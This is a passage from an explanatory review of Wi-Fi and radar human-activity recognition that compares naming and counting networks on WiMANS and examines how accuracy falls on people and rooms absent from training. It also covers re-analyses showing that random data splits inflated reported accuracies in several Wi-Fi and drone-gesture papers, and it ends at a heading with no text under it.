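| Named prediction | Walking | Sitting down | Turning | People right | Total count error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 walking, 3 sitting, 5 walking | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
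| 1 sitting, 3 walking, 5 walking | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 3 | 0 |
| 1 walking, 3 sitting, 5 turning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 3 | 2 |
| 1 walking, 3 sitting, 5 absent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 1 |

After conversion, swapping two people adds no error, while confusing one activity with another adds twice as much as missing a person. The main measure, mean absolute error, divides each scene's total count error by nine, the number of activities, and averages the results over all test scenes. The third row would have an error of 2/9, or 0.22.

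The naming network reached a macro-F1 of 80.02% at 5 GHz when the same people and rooms appeared in training and testing. Bayik and colleagues retrained five earlier Wi-Fi designs for the same task, and these reached 26% to 41%, so the naming network is strong. Counts converted from its output had an error of 0.0909, against 0.0815 for the counting network. Multiplied by nine, these errors are 0.82 and 0.73 miscounts per scene. The difference is small, but the counting network had the lower error in all eight combinations of room and band (each room alone and all three together, on both bands).

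Naming did better on a stricter measure, getting every count in the scene right 68.5% of the time, against 57.8% for counting. But in the scenes where it made a mistake, it got an average of 2.4 of the nine counts wrong, against 1.7 for the counting network. In *AMAR*, Mohammadi and Tabassum (2026) found much the same pattern with other networks. They trained two older designs in each of the three rooms, once to name people's activities and once to predict counts directly. Naming got more whole scenes right in all six comparisons, and counting had the higher F1 score on the counts in five.

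Naming and counting work about equally well for people in the training data, but some uses need names. A care home that wants to know which resident is lying on the floor can enrol its residents, and a count would not help much. Bayik and colleagues accept that counting cannot replace naming in assisted living or personal healthcare. Such a product should be tested on enrolled people, but with recordings from a different day.

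The gap between the networks was widest with five people in the room, when the naming network's error was 0.201 and the counting network's was 0.163. Bayik and colleagues suggest that assigning activities to slots gets harder with more people. Reusing scripts may also have helped the counting network, because every performance of a five-person script line has the same counts but a different assignment of names.

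### Three people for training and three for testing

For the test on new people, Bayik and colleagues trained on three of the volunteers and tested on the other three. For new rooms, they trained on two rooms and tested on the third, with all six people in the training data. The table gives the mean absolute error of the counts and the error of a model that always predicts zero.

| Test | Naming, converted to counts | Counting | Always zero |
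|---|---|---|---|
| Same people, same rooms | 0.0909 | 0.0815 | 0.2849 |
| Three unseen people | 0.1335 | 0.0707 | 0.1389 |
| Unseen room | 0.2469 | 0.1844 | 0.2807 |

The naming network's macro-F1 fell from 80.02% to 33.85% on people who were not in the training data. When its output was converted to counts, the results were barely better than always answering zero. The counting network made about half as many errors.

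The counting network's error is lower on strangers than on familiar people, but only because the scenes in the test on strangers had fewer people. Any scene with four or five people includes someone from each group of three, so this test cannot use it. Its scenes had 1.25 people on average, compared with 2.56 in the ordinary test, and most of them probably had just one. The always-zero error equals the average number of people divided by nine, so it falls as scenes get emptier. Relative to that error, the counting network's error rose from 0.29 to 0.51, and the naming network's rose from 0.32 to 0.96.

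The naming network learned more that applies to strangers than its ratio of 0.96 suggests. In a scene with one person, answering "nobody" produces one miscount, while reporting the wrong activity produces two. A model that always reports one person therefore has to get the activity right half the time just to match the always-zero answer, although guessing among nine activities would be right 11% of the time. The share of scenes with every count right is easier to interpret. It was 20.7% for naming and 54.2% for counting, the reverse of their order under the ordinary test.

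The fall in macro-F1 is harder to interpret because strangers have no slot of their own. The naming network in this test has three slots, each assigned during training to one of the three training people. For the test, Bayik and colleagues assign the three strangers to these slots in list order, and the network cannot infer from the signal which stranger belongs to which slot.

A network that recognised a lone stranger's activity perfectly but picked one of the three slots at random would choose the right slot a third of the time. Its precision, recall and F1 would therefore each be one third for every activity. Its F1 for the "absent" label would be two thirds, because it would label both empty slots correctly a third of the time and one of them correctly otherwise. Macro-F1 would then be 33% over the nine activities, or 37% with "absent" as a tenth class. The naming network scored 33.85%,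 so a network with perfect activity recognition could have had a similar score.

The converted counts ignore slots, so they can show that the naming network did fail to recognise what strangers were doing. It made 1.2 miscounts per scene, against 0.64 for the counting network, while the imaginary network would have made none. The drop from 80% to 34% does not measure how badly the naming network failed.

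Besides being tested on different people, both networks trained on three volunteers instead of six, and on fewer scenes. The smaller training set could explain part of each network's decline, but not the gap between them, since both had the same data. Training on three people and testing on new recordings of the same three would show how much of the decline it explains.

In the new room, the naming network's macro-F1 also fell, to 38.60%, even though all six people were enrolled. Enrolment should have helped more if the network had learned to recognise people by traits that stay the same between rooms, such as build or gait. Some of what it learned about each person was probably specific to the room or the recording session. But a new room also changes how the signal reflects off walls and furniture, which makes activities harder to recognise. The counting network's error rose to 0.66 of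 the always-zero error, compared with 0.51 for new people.

Removing names from the output therefore does little to help recognition in a new room. In *MU-SHOT-Fi* (2026), Radwan and Tabassum started from a network whose output has no names and tested it on WiMANS with a change of both room and frequency band. It got 19.61% of its slots right, rising to 41.97% after they adapted it with unlabelled recordings from the new setting. The adapted network's estimate of how many people were present was still off by 2.12 on average. Always answering "two" would be off by about 1.4, given how many people WiMANS scenes contain.

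### What each network's features contain

Bayik and colleagues ran three tests on the networks themselves, to find out why counting transfers better to strangers.

For the first, they took the 768 features of every test sample with one person in it and asked whether samples from the same person lie close together, or samples of the same activity. The silhouette score measures this. For each sample, let a be its average distance to the other samples in its own group and b its average distance to the samples in the nearest other group. Then

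s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is near 1 when groups are compact and far apart, near 0 when they overlap, and negative when samples lie closer to another group than to their own. A sample with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6. The table gives averages over all samples.

| Samples grouped by | Naming network | Counting network |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.345 | −0.037 |
| Activity | 0.244 | 0.669 |

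The naming network's features cluster more by person than by activity. This is not surprising, because the network has to put each person's activity in the right slot and so needs features that separate people. The counting network's features cluster strongly by activity and not at all by person. This is more informative, because nothing in the network's training stopped it from grouping samples by person.

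The scores are an imperfect measure of personal signatures for two reasons. First, all the samples came from people in the training data, so the scores don't show how either network arranges samples from strangers. Second, WiMANS has only one group of solo recordings per person in each room on each band. For example, all of volunteer 3's solo samples in the classroom at 5 GHz come from the same 99 recordings. Grouping by person within a room is therefore the same as grouping by recording group, so the 0.345 could partly reflect the session.

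The features could still contain identity information even if the silhouette score is near zero, because the score describes their overall arrangement and people could be separable within each activity's cluster. An identity probe, which researchers have used on networks trained on brain signals, would test this directly. Bayik and colleagues warn that the features may still contain recoverable information about the person.

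In the second test, Bayik and colleagues checked whether the difference lies in the features or only in the last layer. They froze both trained networks and fitted the same kind of new layer to each one's features, training it to predict counts. For each activity, this layer computes a weighted sum of the 768 features and replaces negative results with zero. The table compares its errors with those of each network's own output.

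| Features | Output layer | Familiar people | Unseen people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming network | Its own, converted to counts | 0.0909 | 0.1335 |
| Naming network | New counting layer | 0.1121 | 0.1120 |
| Counting network | Its own | 0.0815 | 0.0707 |
| Counting network | New counting layer | 0.0830 | 0.0865 |

With the same kind of output layer, the counting network's features gave 26% lower error on familiar people and 23% lower on strangers. Bayik and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from what the networks learned to represent.

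The results support a weaker version of that claim. On strangers, the gap between the two networks was 0.063 with their own outputs but only 0.026 with the new layer. So more than half of the gap may come from the way the naming network turns its features into an answer for each slot. The test also favours the counting network, because its features were trained with this kind of layer on top. On familiar people, the naming network's own output gave better counts than the new layer (0.0909 against 0.1121), so its features contain count information that a weighted sum cannot extract.

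For the third test, Bayik and colleagues shuffled the 270 time steps of each picture, each about 11 milliseconds long, in the same way for every training and test sample, and retrained the counting network. This kept all the values but moved neighbouring moments far apart. The error rose from 0.0815 to 0.2035, and the share of scenes with every count right fell from 57.8% to 31.2%. Shuffling the 270 channels instead raised the error only to 0.0898.

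The network clearly depends on how the signal changes from one moment to the next, as one would hope if it recognises movement. But an error of 0.2035 is still well below the 0.2849 for always answering zero, so some of its performance doesn't need the order. The result also depends on the type of network. ConvNeXt-Tiny combines neighbouring pixels, and its pretraining on photographs prepared it for pictures in which neighbours are related. It would struggle with any shuffled picture, whatever the picture showed. (Without the pretraining, the counting network failed completely and answered zero for everything.)

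This test reveals little about identity, because scrambling destroys personal signatures that unfold over time, such as walking rhythm, along with activity structure. Bayik and colleagues ran it only on the counting network and only on familiar people. Running it on the naming network would show whether recognising people depends on time order as much as recognising activities does. If scrambling barely affected identification, the naming network would probably be using something static, such as the person's build or the state of the room.

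### Removing names without counting

The two networks differ in their outputs and loss functions as well as in whether their labels contain names. One chooses a category for each person, while the other estimates quantities. Any of these differences could affect how well they work on strangers. A third design, which chooses a category for each person but has no names in its labels, would help to separate these explanations.

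AMAR, the system that Mohammadi and Tabassum built, works this way. It has six output slots, none of which belongs to anybody, and each slot gives an activity or "no person". During training, an algorithm pairs the slots with the true activities in whichever way gives the lowest total loss:

L = min over σ of Σ ℓ(y_i, ŷ_σ(i))

Here y_i is the i-th true activity (with "no person" filling the rest of the list), σ is a pairing of true activities with slots, ŷ_σ(i) is the prediction in the slot paired with activity i, and ℓ is the usual classification loss. If one person is walking and another is jumping, the predictions "walking, jumping" and "jumping, walking" get the same loss, so the network never has to learn which person is doing which activity.

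Mohammadi and Tabassum argue that training on pairs of user and activity makes a network learn the traits of particular users and so perform worse on new ones. But they tested AMAR only on rooms and people from its training data, where it got every count right in 33.8% of scenes, against 19.7% for the best of the older methods. Bayik and colleagues included a version of AMAR in their ordinary test, where its error was 0.1824, more than twice that of their counting network. It is hard to attribute this gap to the output format, because AMAR has 0.3 million parameters and no pretraining, while the counting network has 28 million and was pretrained on photographs. A more useful test would be to fit the larger network with AMAR's output and loss and try it on strangers. If it did as well as counting, the names were probably the problem, but if it did as badly as naming, the cause was something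 else about choosing a category for each person.

All of this evidence comes from six people of similar age and one pair of computers. Bayik and colleagues used three of the 20 possible ways to divide six people into a training trio and a test trio. They estimated the difference in error between the two networks on people not seen in training at 0.063, with a 95% interval from 0.060 to 0.066. That interval comes from resampling test scenes, so it reflects only how precisely they measured these six volunteers, and the uncertainty about people in general is much larger.

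There are at least two public datasets for recognising several people's activities over Wi-Fi, although Bayik and colleagues describe WiMANS as the only one. *Cross-Domain Multi-Person Human Activity Recognition via Near-Field Wi-Fi Sensing* (2025) presents the other, NFS-Fi, which has 64,823 samples from six environments and participants numbered up to at least 49. It uses Wi-Fi devices close to each person, so different people's signals should be easier to separate than in WiMANS, which may make recognition easier. NFS-Fi also has enough participants for researchers to test on people left out of training and still train on dozens of others.

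## Wi-Fi and radar recognition of a newcomer

The WiMANS naming network may fail on strangers largely because it has to tell people apart. Most Wi-Fi systems monitor one person at a time and output only an activity, but their accuracy can still fall by half on a newcomer. Some researchers have recorded the same person on more than one day, which helps to separate the effect of a new person from that of a new recording session.

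### How a body, its position and the room alter the signal

A Wi-Fi signal reaches the receiver along many paths at once. Radwan, Yildirim and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial-cum-Survey on Self-Supervised Learning for Wi-Fi Sensing*, describe how it reflects, bends and scatters off objects and people on the way. The receiver measures the sum of all the paths. At radio frequency f, this sum is

H(f) = Σ A_p · e^(−j2πf·τ_p)

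where path p has strength A_p and delay τ_p. The delay determines the phase, the point in its cycle at which the wave arrives. Waves that arrive in step add up, and waves that arrive out of step partly cancel.

If a wall reflection has strength 1 and the reflection from a person's body has strength 0.3, the total lies between 0.7 and 1.3. At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 cm, so making the body's path 3 cm longer takes the total from one extreme to the other. If a movement raises the total from 0.7 to 1.3, the same movement by somebody whose path starts out 3 cm longer lowers it from 1.3 to 0.7. A broader body changes the strength of the body's reflection, and moving a bookcase changes the other paths. Elkelany, Ross and Mckeever add in *Identifying Subject Bias in WiFi-based Human Activity Recognition Evaluation Methods* that age and clothing can also affect the signal.

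Radar sends out its own signal and measures the distance, direction and speed of whatever reflects it. Software can remove most of the room by subtracting reflections that don't move. The remaining signal still depends on the person's height, build and way of moving, and on the radar's viewing angle.

### Eight people and 48 recordings

*FuseFi* (Dong, Yang and Srivastava, 2025) recognises activities from ordinary Wi-Fi traffic, such as that from phones streaming video, whereas most earlier systems send extra packets just for sensing. Eight people each walked, ran, boxed, waved their hands, sat and circled their arms for two minutes per activity, in one office with fixed equipment. The researchers cut each recording into 30 non-overlapping four-second windows and split all 1,440 windows at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. They then repeated the evaluation with leave-one-subject-out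 (LOSO) testing. They ran both tests again on WiFall-Action, a public dataset of ten people, where they also tested an earlier network, CSI-BERT2.

| System and data | Random split | LOSO |
|---|---|---|
| FuseFi, its own dataset | 96.9% | 41.6% |
| FuseFi, WiFall-Action | 89.6% | 43.2% |
| CSI-BERT2, WiFall-Action | 88.1% | 40.1% |

Random guessing among the six activities in the first row would be right 16.7% of the time. Accuracy falls for both FuseFi and CSI-BERT2, which has a different design and about 35 times as many parameters, so the fall is not specific to one network.

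Part of the 96.9% may come from recognising recordings, as with the WISDM-19 phone data. Each of the 48 recordings contains two minutes of one person doing one activity, and about 24 of its 30 windows go into the 80% used to develop the model. The model could then predict the label from details such as where the person stood during the recording.

Few Wi-Fi studies test recognition on people absent from the training data. Elkelany and colleagues reviewed 27 studies published between 2021 and 2024 and found only one that used full leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) evaluation. In that study of 20 participants, accuracy fell only from 94.00% under ten-fold cross-validation to 91.27% under LOSO, so accuracy does not always fall steeply.

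### Two minutes of calibration

Dong and colleagues also tested how much labelled data from the newcomer would restore the accuracy. For each of the eight people, they trained the network on the other seven and froze its encoder, the part that turns a window of signal into a list of features. They then took five labelled windows of each activity from the new person, two minutes of data in all, and fitted a new linear layer to them. This layer gives each activity a a score:

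s_a = w_a · z + b_a

Here z is the list of features for one window, and w_a and b_a are the weights and the constant for activity a. The predicted activity is the one with the highest score. On other windows from the same person, accuracy reached 91.3%. With ten windows per activity (four minutes of data), it reached 94.7%.

Since the encoder did not change, its features must already have contained enough information to separate this person's activities. If boxing and waving had produced the same features, no last-layer weights could have told them apart. The original last layer failed because it had learned where seven other people's activities lie in the feature space, and the newcomer's lie elsewhere. Likewise, a few labelled windows were enough in the walking and stairs example because the newcomer's two averages were unfamiliar but well separated.

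However, the calibration and test windows come from the same six recordings, so the new layer may have learned to tell those recordings apart, partly by details that would differ the next day. Dong and colleagues regard this kind of calibration as a practical way to deploy such systems. To support that, they would need to calibrate on one day and test on another. Fitting the same layer to an untrained encoder's features would show how much the data from the other seven people contributed.

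### A new person is also a new session

Dong and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall under LOSO. Seven people may be too few to train on. Each person's recordings were also partly tied to particular sessions, so LOSO may also be testing on a new session, where reflections, interference, device placement and other traffic on the channel can differ. Their dataset has no second session for anyone, so it can't be used to separate the effect of a new person from that of a new session.

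The system in *SHARP* (Meneghello, Garlisi and colleagues, 2021) uses the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that movement causes. When a body part moves, the path of the signal it reflects gets longer or shorter, and the signal's phase rotates at a rate proportional to how fast the path length changes. At 5 GHz, the phase rotates about 17 times a second when the path lengthens by one metre per second. The phase of a reflection from a wall does not rotate. Sorting the signal by rotation rate therefore gives a record of the speeds present in the room, in which still furniture appears only at zero.

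Wi-Fi routers make this difficult because they add random phase errors to every packet. Earlier researchers cancelled the errors by comparing two antennas, which also removed some of the movement information. Because an error affects all the paths in a packet equally, Meneghello and colleagues estimated the separate paths and used the strongest as the reference for correcting the others.

A small network was trained on one volunteer in a bedroom to distinguish walking, running, jumping, sitting and an empty room. It was then tested on recordings from other days, with two other volunteers and in two other rooms. The last column of the table gives the results for the same network with the older phase correction.

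| Test recordings | SHARP | Older phase correction |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back part of the training recordings | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Same person, same room, another day | 99.8% | 59.8% |
| New person, same room, another day | 99.3% | 76.0% |
| Same person, new room | 99.8% | 59.4% |
| New person, new room, another day | 96.0% | 60.3% |

With the older correction, accuracy fell by 39 points when the same person came back to the same room on another day. It fell by 23 points for a new person in that room, and with LOSO alone it would have been easy to attribute that fall to the new person. Three earlier systems that Meneghello and colleagues retrained on the same recordings matched SHARP on the held-back data but also lost substantial accuracy when only the day changed.

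SHARP's results are the best evidence that Wi-Fi recognition can work on strangers, but they cover only two strangers and activities that differ greatly in speed. When the person and the room both changed, the system recognised only 81% of the walking and confused the rest with running. Meneghello and colleagues also retrained the system with standing still, arm gymnastics, and sitting down or standing up added to the activities. They say that telling these apart requires finer details that depend on the person, and therefore training data from that person. They tested this larger set only on the volunteer who had supplied the training data, and accuracy was 95.4% in a new room.

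### Another team's recordings

In *Exposing the CSI*, Cominelli, Gringoli and Restuccia (2023) ran SHARP on their own recordings of three people in three rooms (a laboratory, a small office and a large hall), made with newer Wi-Fi equipment. They recorded one volunteer in the laboratory twice on the first day, a few hours apart, and again on the second day. The routers stayed in place throughout the laboratory recordings. This allowed a direct comparison between a new person and that volunteer recorded later.

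For the five categories in the original SHARP study, accuracy was almost 90% at best when the training and test data came from the same person in the same room. Nearly all the errors were between walking and running. Accuracy fell on a new person, but it fell almost as much on the original person recorded some hours or a day later.

Three people are too few to show how much people differ, and the results also depend on the features each system uses. SHARP discards the signal from anything that doesn't move, so a returning volunteer's recordings should vary less between sessions in its features than in the raw signal strength FuseFi uses. Session changes may therefore account for more of FuseFi's drop in accuracy, but the comparison in *Exposing the CSI* does not measure their effect.

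In a new room, the system did only slightly better than guessing, even with the person it was trained on, far below the 99.8% in the original study. Cominelli and colleagues suggest that the original rooms were similar in size, while theirs were deliberately different. They also had to adapt SHARP's signal processing to the newer Wi-Fi standard, which may have reduced accuracy somewhat.

Guarino, Nascita and colleagues (*XAI2CSI*, 2026) trained a different network on the same recordings, using signal strength, phase differences between antennas, or both. They tested on the last 20% of each recording. Models trained on every person and condition scored between 88% and 98%. Accuracy was at most 65% on a person left out of training and at most 28% in a room left out of training. Guessing among the five categories would give 20%.

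One of those categories is the empty room, which the dataset records separately for each volunteer's session. When Guarino and colleagues left one volunteer out, models using signal strength alone or phase differences alone often mistook that volunteer's empty-room recording for an activity. A personal signature cannot explain this error, because nobody was in the room. The models were responding to some change in the laboratory or the equipment between sessions. A model given both kinds of input recognised the empty room almost perfectly but still struggled with running and sitting, so some of the remaining difficulty may be personal.

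Guarino and colleagues also used SAGE to examine which inputs the models relied on. SAGE estimates each input's contribution by comparing the model's errors with and without it, over many combinations of the other inputs. The model trained on everybody relied almost entirely on signal strength, which they call "a leaky shortcut" because it depends on the particular person and room. Their accuracy figures only partly support this. On a new person, models that used signal strength did better than the one that used only phase differences, so signal strength must also contain something that different people share. Phase differences helped only when the room or the receiver's position changed. SAGE shows which inputs a model uses, but not whether the model uses them to recognize the person or the activity.

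### Identifying people by radar

Radar signals can carry a lot of information about who a person is without making activity recognition fail on strangers. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gait*, recorded 11 people with a radar that uses waves about 5 mm long. Its software turns each moment into a cloud of points, each with a position and a speed. The volunteers wandered around a conference room, sat down on a chair and lay down on a bed or sofa, repeating each sequence 50 times. The researchers divided the recordings into seven activities, including the transitions between standing, sitting and lying, and cut them into clips of about 1.1 seconds.

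A network trained to identify the person was right on 70.2% of clips, compared with 9.1% for guessing. It did best on people going from sitting to lying down (80.8%) and worst on standing and walking (62.5%), where a short clip may contain a stop or a turn. The researchers also trained one version on only the overall shape of the points, which reached 67.1%, and another on their movement over time, which reached 69.6%. Build and manner of moving therefore each identify people almost as well as the two together.

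These scores are for people who were also in the training data. The researchers divided each person's clips of an activity into five consecutive blocks and held out one at a time. They recorded on several days and had the volunteers change their outer clothing, but they did not hold out whole days, so some of the 70.2% may still reflect the recording session.

Another network, which Wang and colleagues trained on the same data to recognise the seven activities, reached 95.7% under LOSO, so testing it on familiar people could have added at most 4.3 points. The signal plainly contained personal signatures, but the network either did not use them or had enough information about the activities to do without them. Sitting, lying and standing put the body at different heights, which are easy to see in a cloud of points, and the software had already removed each person's horizontal position in the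 room. The radar and the room also stayed the same for everyone, so a new person brought fewer other changes than in most Wi-Fi studies, although the different sensor and activities make a direct comparison impossible.

### Ranking radar models on unseen people

Other radar results show larger drops in accuracy. Mueller, Zanca and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Raw-IQ Radar Encoder for Cross-Sensor Human Sensing*, trained an encoder on unlabelled recordings from several kinds of radar, then froze it and fitted a small classifier for each dataset. They compared it with earlier models on the same splits. The table gives results for two datasets, using the version of their encoder that was not trained on data from the radar being tested.

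| Model | Activities, familiar people | Activities, two unseen people | Gaits and activities, people mixed | Gaits and activities, LOSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues' encoder | 99.2% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 69.3% |
| GRT | 99.4% | 46.8% | 91.5% | 53.2% |
| RadMamba | 93.0% | 86.5% | 81.0% | 61.0% |
| Spectrogram network | 98.1% | 88.2% | 72.3% | 58.3% |
| RDAT (CubeLearn version) | 99.2% | 76.5% | 63.3% | 39.2% |

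GRT is a large radar model pretrained on a million recorded frames from a single sensor. RadMamba and the spectrogram network take a plot of speed over time as input, and RDAT learns part of the signal processing.

On the activity data in the first two columns, the five models' scores were within about six points of each other on familiar people but spread over 41 points on unseen people. GRT scored highest on familiar people and lowest on unseen people. A researcher who had only the scores on familiar people would have had some reason to choose it.

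The gait dataset in the last two columns contains 11 activities and styles of walking. Its random split assigns whole recordings to training or test, so adjacent windows of one recording can't inflate the score. The new encoder still lost 20.7 points under LOSO, and GRT lost 38.3. Mueller and colleagues do not report a test of the same people on another day, so a change of session may account for some of the drop. The dataset lists six participants under five subject codes, and only four codes had enough data to serve as the held-out person.

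The fall in accuracy also depends on which movements the system has to tell apart. The collection that supplied the activity data includes two sets of gestures, each also with two unseen users. GRT lost 53 points on the activities, 27 on hand gestures and only 3 on arm gestures, where its 96.4% on newcomers was the best result of any model. A single number for a sensor or a model therefore can't describe how much accuracy falls on newcomers.

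## Re-examined papers that reported near-perfect accuracy

FuseFi reports a high score on people the system was trained on and a low score on new people. Most Wi-Fi papers report only a score on people the system was trained on, so anyone who wants a score on new people has to rebuild the system. Domonkos Varga, a researcher at Nokia Bell Labs in Budapest, has rebuilt the systems from six of these papers since 2024. In 2026 Varga also criticised a system that recognises gestures made to rescue drones, working from the published text alone.

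### Six Wi-Fi papers, rerun

Most of the six papers turn the Wi-Fi signal into pictures and train an image-recognition network on them. ImgFi (Zhang and Jiao, 2023) draws a recurrence plot, which marks pairs of moments when the signal has similar values. In a second paper that year, Jiao and Zhang rescaled the signal to run from −1 to 1 and gave the pixel for moments i and j the value sin(φ_i − φ_j), where φ_i is the arccosine of the rescaled signal at moment i. Jawad and Alaziz (2022) used colour to show the signal strength of 30 frequencies over time. Shahverdi and colleagues made similar pictures in a 2023 article and a 2024 book chapter, then applied edge-detecting filters to them. Moshiri and colleagues (2021) compared four networks, only one of which used pictures.

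These researchers used three public datasets. WiAR has ten people and 16 actions. Widar3.0, as used here, has five people and six hand gestures. In CSI-HAR, which Moshiri and colleagues recorded, three people performed seven activities 20 times each.

Varga rebuilt the networks and trained each one twice, first on a random split and then with all of each person's data on the same side of the split. *Critical Analysis of Data Leakage in WiFi CSI-Based Human Action Recognition* (Varga, 2024) covers ImgFi. *Exposing Data Leakage in Wi-Fi CSI-Based Human Action Recognition* (Varga, 2024) covers Jiao and Zhang, Jawad and Alaziz, and the 2023 article by Shahverdi and colleagues. *Mitigating Data Leakage in a WiFi CSI Benchmark for Human Action Recognition* (Varga, 2024) covers Moshiri and colleagues, and *Why Partitioning Matters* (Varga and Cao, 2025) covers the book chapter. The table shows one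 network from each paper. The ImgFi rows give average recall, which equals accuracy when every activity has the same number of examples.

| Original paper | Dataset | Original split | Reported | Rerun, random split | Rerun, people kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Jiao (ImgFi) | WiAR | Not described | 99.8% | 99.0% | 22.8% |
| Zhang and Jiao (ImgFi) | Widar3.0 | Not described | 99.8% | 99.5% | 45.6% |
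| Jiao and Zhang | WiAR | 70/15/15 | 99.4% | 95.5% | 23.1% |
| Jiao and Zhang | Widar3.0 | 70/15/15 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 45.6% |
| Jawad and Alaziz | WiAR | 50/50 | 100% | 98% | 21.5% |
| Moshiri and colleagues | CSI-HAR | 75/25 | 95.5% | 92.2% | 66.4% |
| Shahverdi and colleagues, 2023 | CSI-HAR | Not confirmed, probably 80/20 | 97.9% | 97.0% | 61.4% |
| Shahverdi and colleagues, 2024 | CSI-HAR | 80/20 | 92% | 92.9% | 60.7% |

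Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time on WiAR, 17% on Widar3.0 and 14% on CSI-HAR. The networks had therefore learned something that carries over to new people, though much less than the published scores suggest.

The reruns are also good evidence of how the original researchers split their data. Zhang and Jiao did not describe their split, but a random one reproduces their score to within a point, while a split that puts different people in the training and test sets falls 54 to 77 points short. Jiao and Zhang gave proportions that included 15%, which would be one and a half of their ten volunteers, and this suggests they did not split the data by person. A random split does not always reproduce the reported score, however. ResNet50, another of Jiao and Zhang's networks, had a reported accuracy of 99.4% on WiAR but reached only 80.1% in the random-split rerun. Varga suspects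 that the original researchers enlarged their training data with altered copies without saying so.

The fall of more than 70 points on WiAR probably has more than one cause. The dataset as Varga used it has 62,415 pictures, or about 390 for each person and action. A recurrence plot shows only one of the many signals that Wi-Fi equipment records at once. If each signal became its own picture, a random split would have put simultaneous recordings of the same arm wave into both the training and test data. Varga does not discuss this possibility and attributes the fall to having the same people in both sets. Simultaneous recordings can't be the whole explanation, because Jawad and Alaziz combined 30 frequencies in each picture and their accuracy fell just as far.

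Each of CSI-HAR's 420 examples is one complete performance of an activity, so no window in the test data has a neighbour in training. Testing on people who were not in the training data still lowered accuracy by 26 to 36 percentage points, depending on the network. Some of that drop may be due to the recording session rather than the person, since nothing in the dataset's description indicates that a volunteer's 20 repetitions came from different days. Some may also be due to training on two people instead of three.

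The low scores are rough estimates of performance on people absent from the training data, because each CSI-HAR rerun tested on a single volunteer with 140 recordings. Testing on each of the three volunteers in turn would have taken only three training runs. Results for individual activities also differed between reruns, even with the same volunteer held out. In the rerun of Moshiri and colleagues' networks, falls were easy to recognise and lying down was hard, but in the rerun of the book chapter, falls were among the worst affected activities.

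Varga also kept the original training settings where the papers gave them, and the original researchers had presumably chosen those to suit their own splits. When no one appeared in both the training and test data, accuracy on the training data kept rising while accuracy on the held-out people levelled off. This is a sign of overfitting, which other settings might have reduced. The 23% accuracy therefore applies to these networks trained in this way, and SHARP did far better on the two people who weren't in its training data.

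### Edge filters and smaller networks

Comparing methods on a random split is also risky here. The 2023 article by Shahverdi and colleagues studied the benefit of edge filters, the best of which raised accuracy from 91.2% to 97.9%. Varga's rerun on a random split gave nearly the same gain, from 90.1% to 97.0%. On the held-out volunteer, the gain shrank to 2.8 points (58.6% to 61.4%), or about four recordings out of 140. The network of Moshiri and colleagues, which uses plain pictures without edge filters, scored 66.4% on the same dataset. Edge filters may help a little on new people, but one volunteer is too few to tell.

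Varga and Cao made a similar comparison for quantisation, which shrinks a network by storing its weights with fewer bits. Under the random split, accuracy stayed at about 93% down to 5 bits and was still 46.4% at 2 bits. On the held-out volunteer, it fell from 60.7% at full precision to 52.9% at 3 bits and 17.1% at 2 bits, close to guessing. They conclude that a faulty split can hide the damage done by compression. The 2-bit result supports this, but few people would deploy a network that had lost half its accuracy on people it was trained on. At 3 bits, accuracy on the new volunteer had dropped by less than 8 points, while the random-split score had fallen sharply by 4 bits. The random split therefore did not hide any damage at 3 bits.

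### Gestures made to a rescue drone

Liu and Szirányi (2021) describe the drone system in *Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation based on Deep Learning*. A person on the ground waves both arms to call the drone ("Attention") or one arm to dismiss it ("Cancel"). The system also recognises eight other poses and movements, including kicking, squatting and making a phone call. The OpenPose software finds 18 points on the body in each camera image, such as the elbows and knees, and a small neural network identifies the gesture from those points.

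The 9,869 samples came from six members of the laboratory, four men and two women in their twenties, who also took part in the live test. Liu and Szirányi trained on 90% of the samples and tested on the other 10%, and reported 99.47% accuracy on the training data and 99.09% on the test data.

Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, argues that the training and test sets contained the same people. Varga did not rerun the experiment, but inferred this from the size of the split, the training curves and the confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the system mistakes each gesture for each of the others.

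The size of the split is the strongest evidence that the same people appear in both the training and test sets. If six people contribute equally, each supplies about 17% of the data, so a 10% test set can't consist of whole people. Varga infers that Liu and Szirányi pooled all the video frames and divided them at random, which would put frames from everyone in both sets. Liu and Szirányi give only the proportions and do not say that the split was random or by frame. Varga's summary fairly describes the overlap as "highly likely", but Varga also calls it "mathematically unavoidable", which is too strong because one person might have supplied exactly a tenth of the samples.

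In Liu and Szirányi's paper, training and test accuracy rise almost together to about 99% over successive passes through the data, and test error stays slightly below training error. Varga regards this as typical of training and test sets that are not independent. In the Wi-Fi reruns, the curves stayed close under a random split but diverged when no person appeared in both sets, which supports this reading.

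Even so, the curves could stay close because the task is easy. A test curve slightly ahead of the training curve is also less suspicious than it looks. Keras, the software Liu and Szirányi used, averages the training score over a whole pass through the training data, while the network is still improving, but measures the test score at the end of the pass.

Varga also finds the confusion matrix implausibly clean, since real gestures should sometimes resemble each other. But at 99.09% accuracy, the network got only about nine of roughly 987 samples (a tenth of the 9,869) wrong. Any matrix with so few errors will look almost clean, so it adds little to what the accuracy figure already shows.

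On this evidence, the test set very probably contained people from the training data. The published text is not enough to determine how much this raised the score. Some of the 99.09% may come from neighbouring frames, which are a fraction of a second apart and show nearly the same pose, and some from each person's body proportions, such as arm length. LOSO evaluation would measure accuracy on people absent from the training data, and holding out whole videos of people in the training data would show how much the neighbouring frames contributed.

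Accuracy could drop only modestly on people who weren't in the training data. Kicking, sitting and squatting put the body in very different positions, and the radar model GRT recognized arm gestures almost as well from new users as from users it had trained on. Varga concludes that the reported performance reflects the weakness of the protocol and not the effectiveness of the method, but the evidence doesn't establish that without a rerun. Still, Liu and Szirányi offer no evidence that their system works on new people, who are most of the people a rescue drone will encounter.

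Varga reports no reply from Liu and Szirányi, and the Wi-Fi re-analyses report none from the researchers they criticise. A one-sentence reply could settle how the data were split.

### Asking language models to find the flaw

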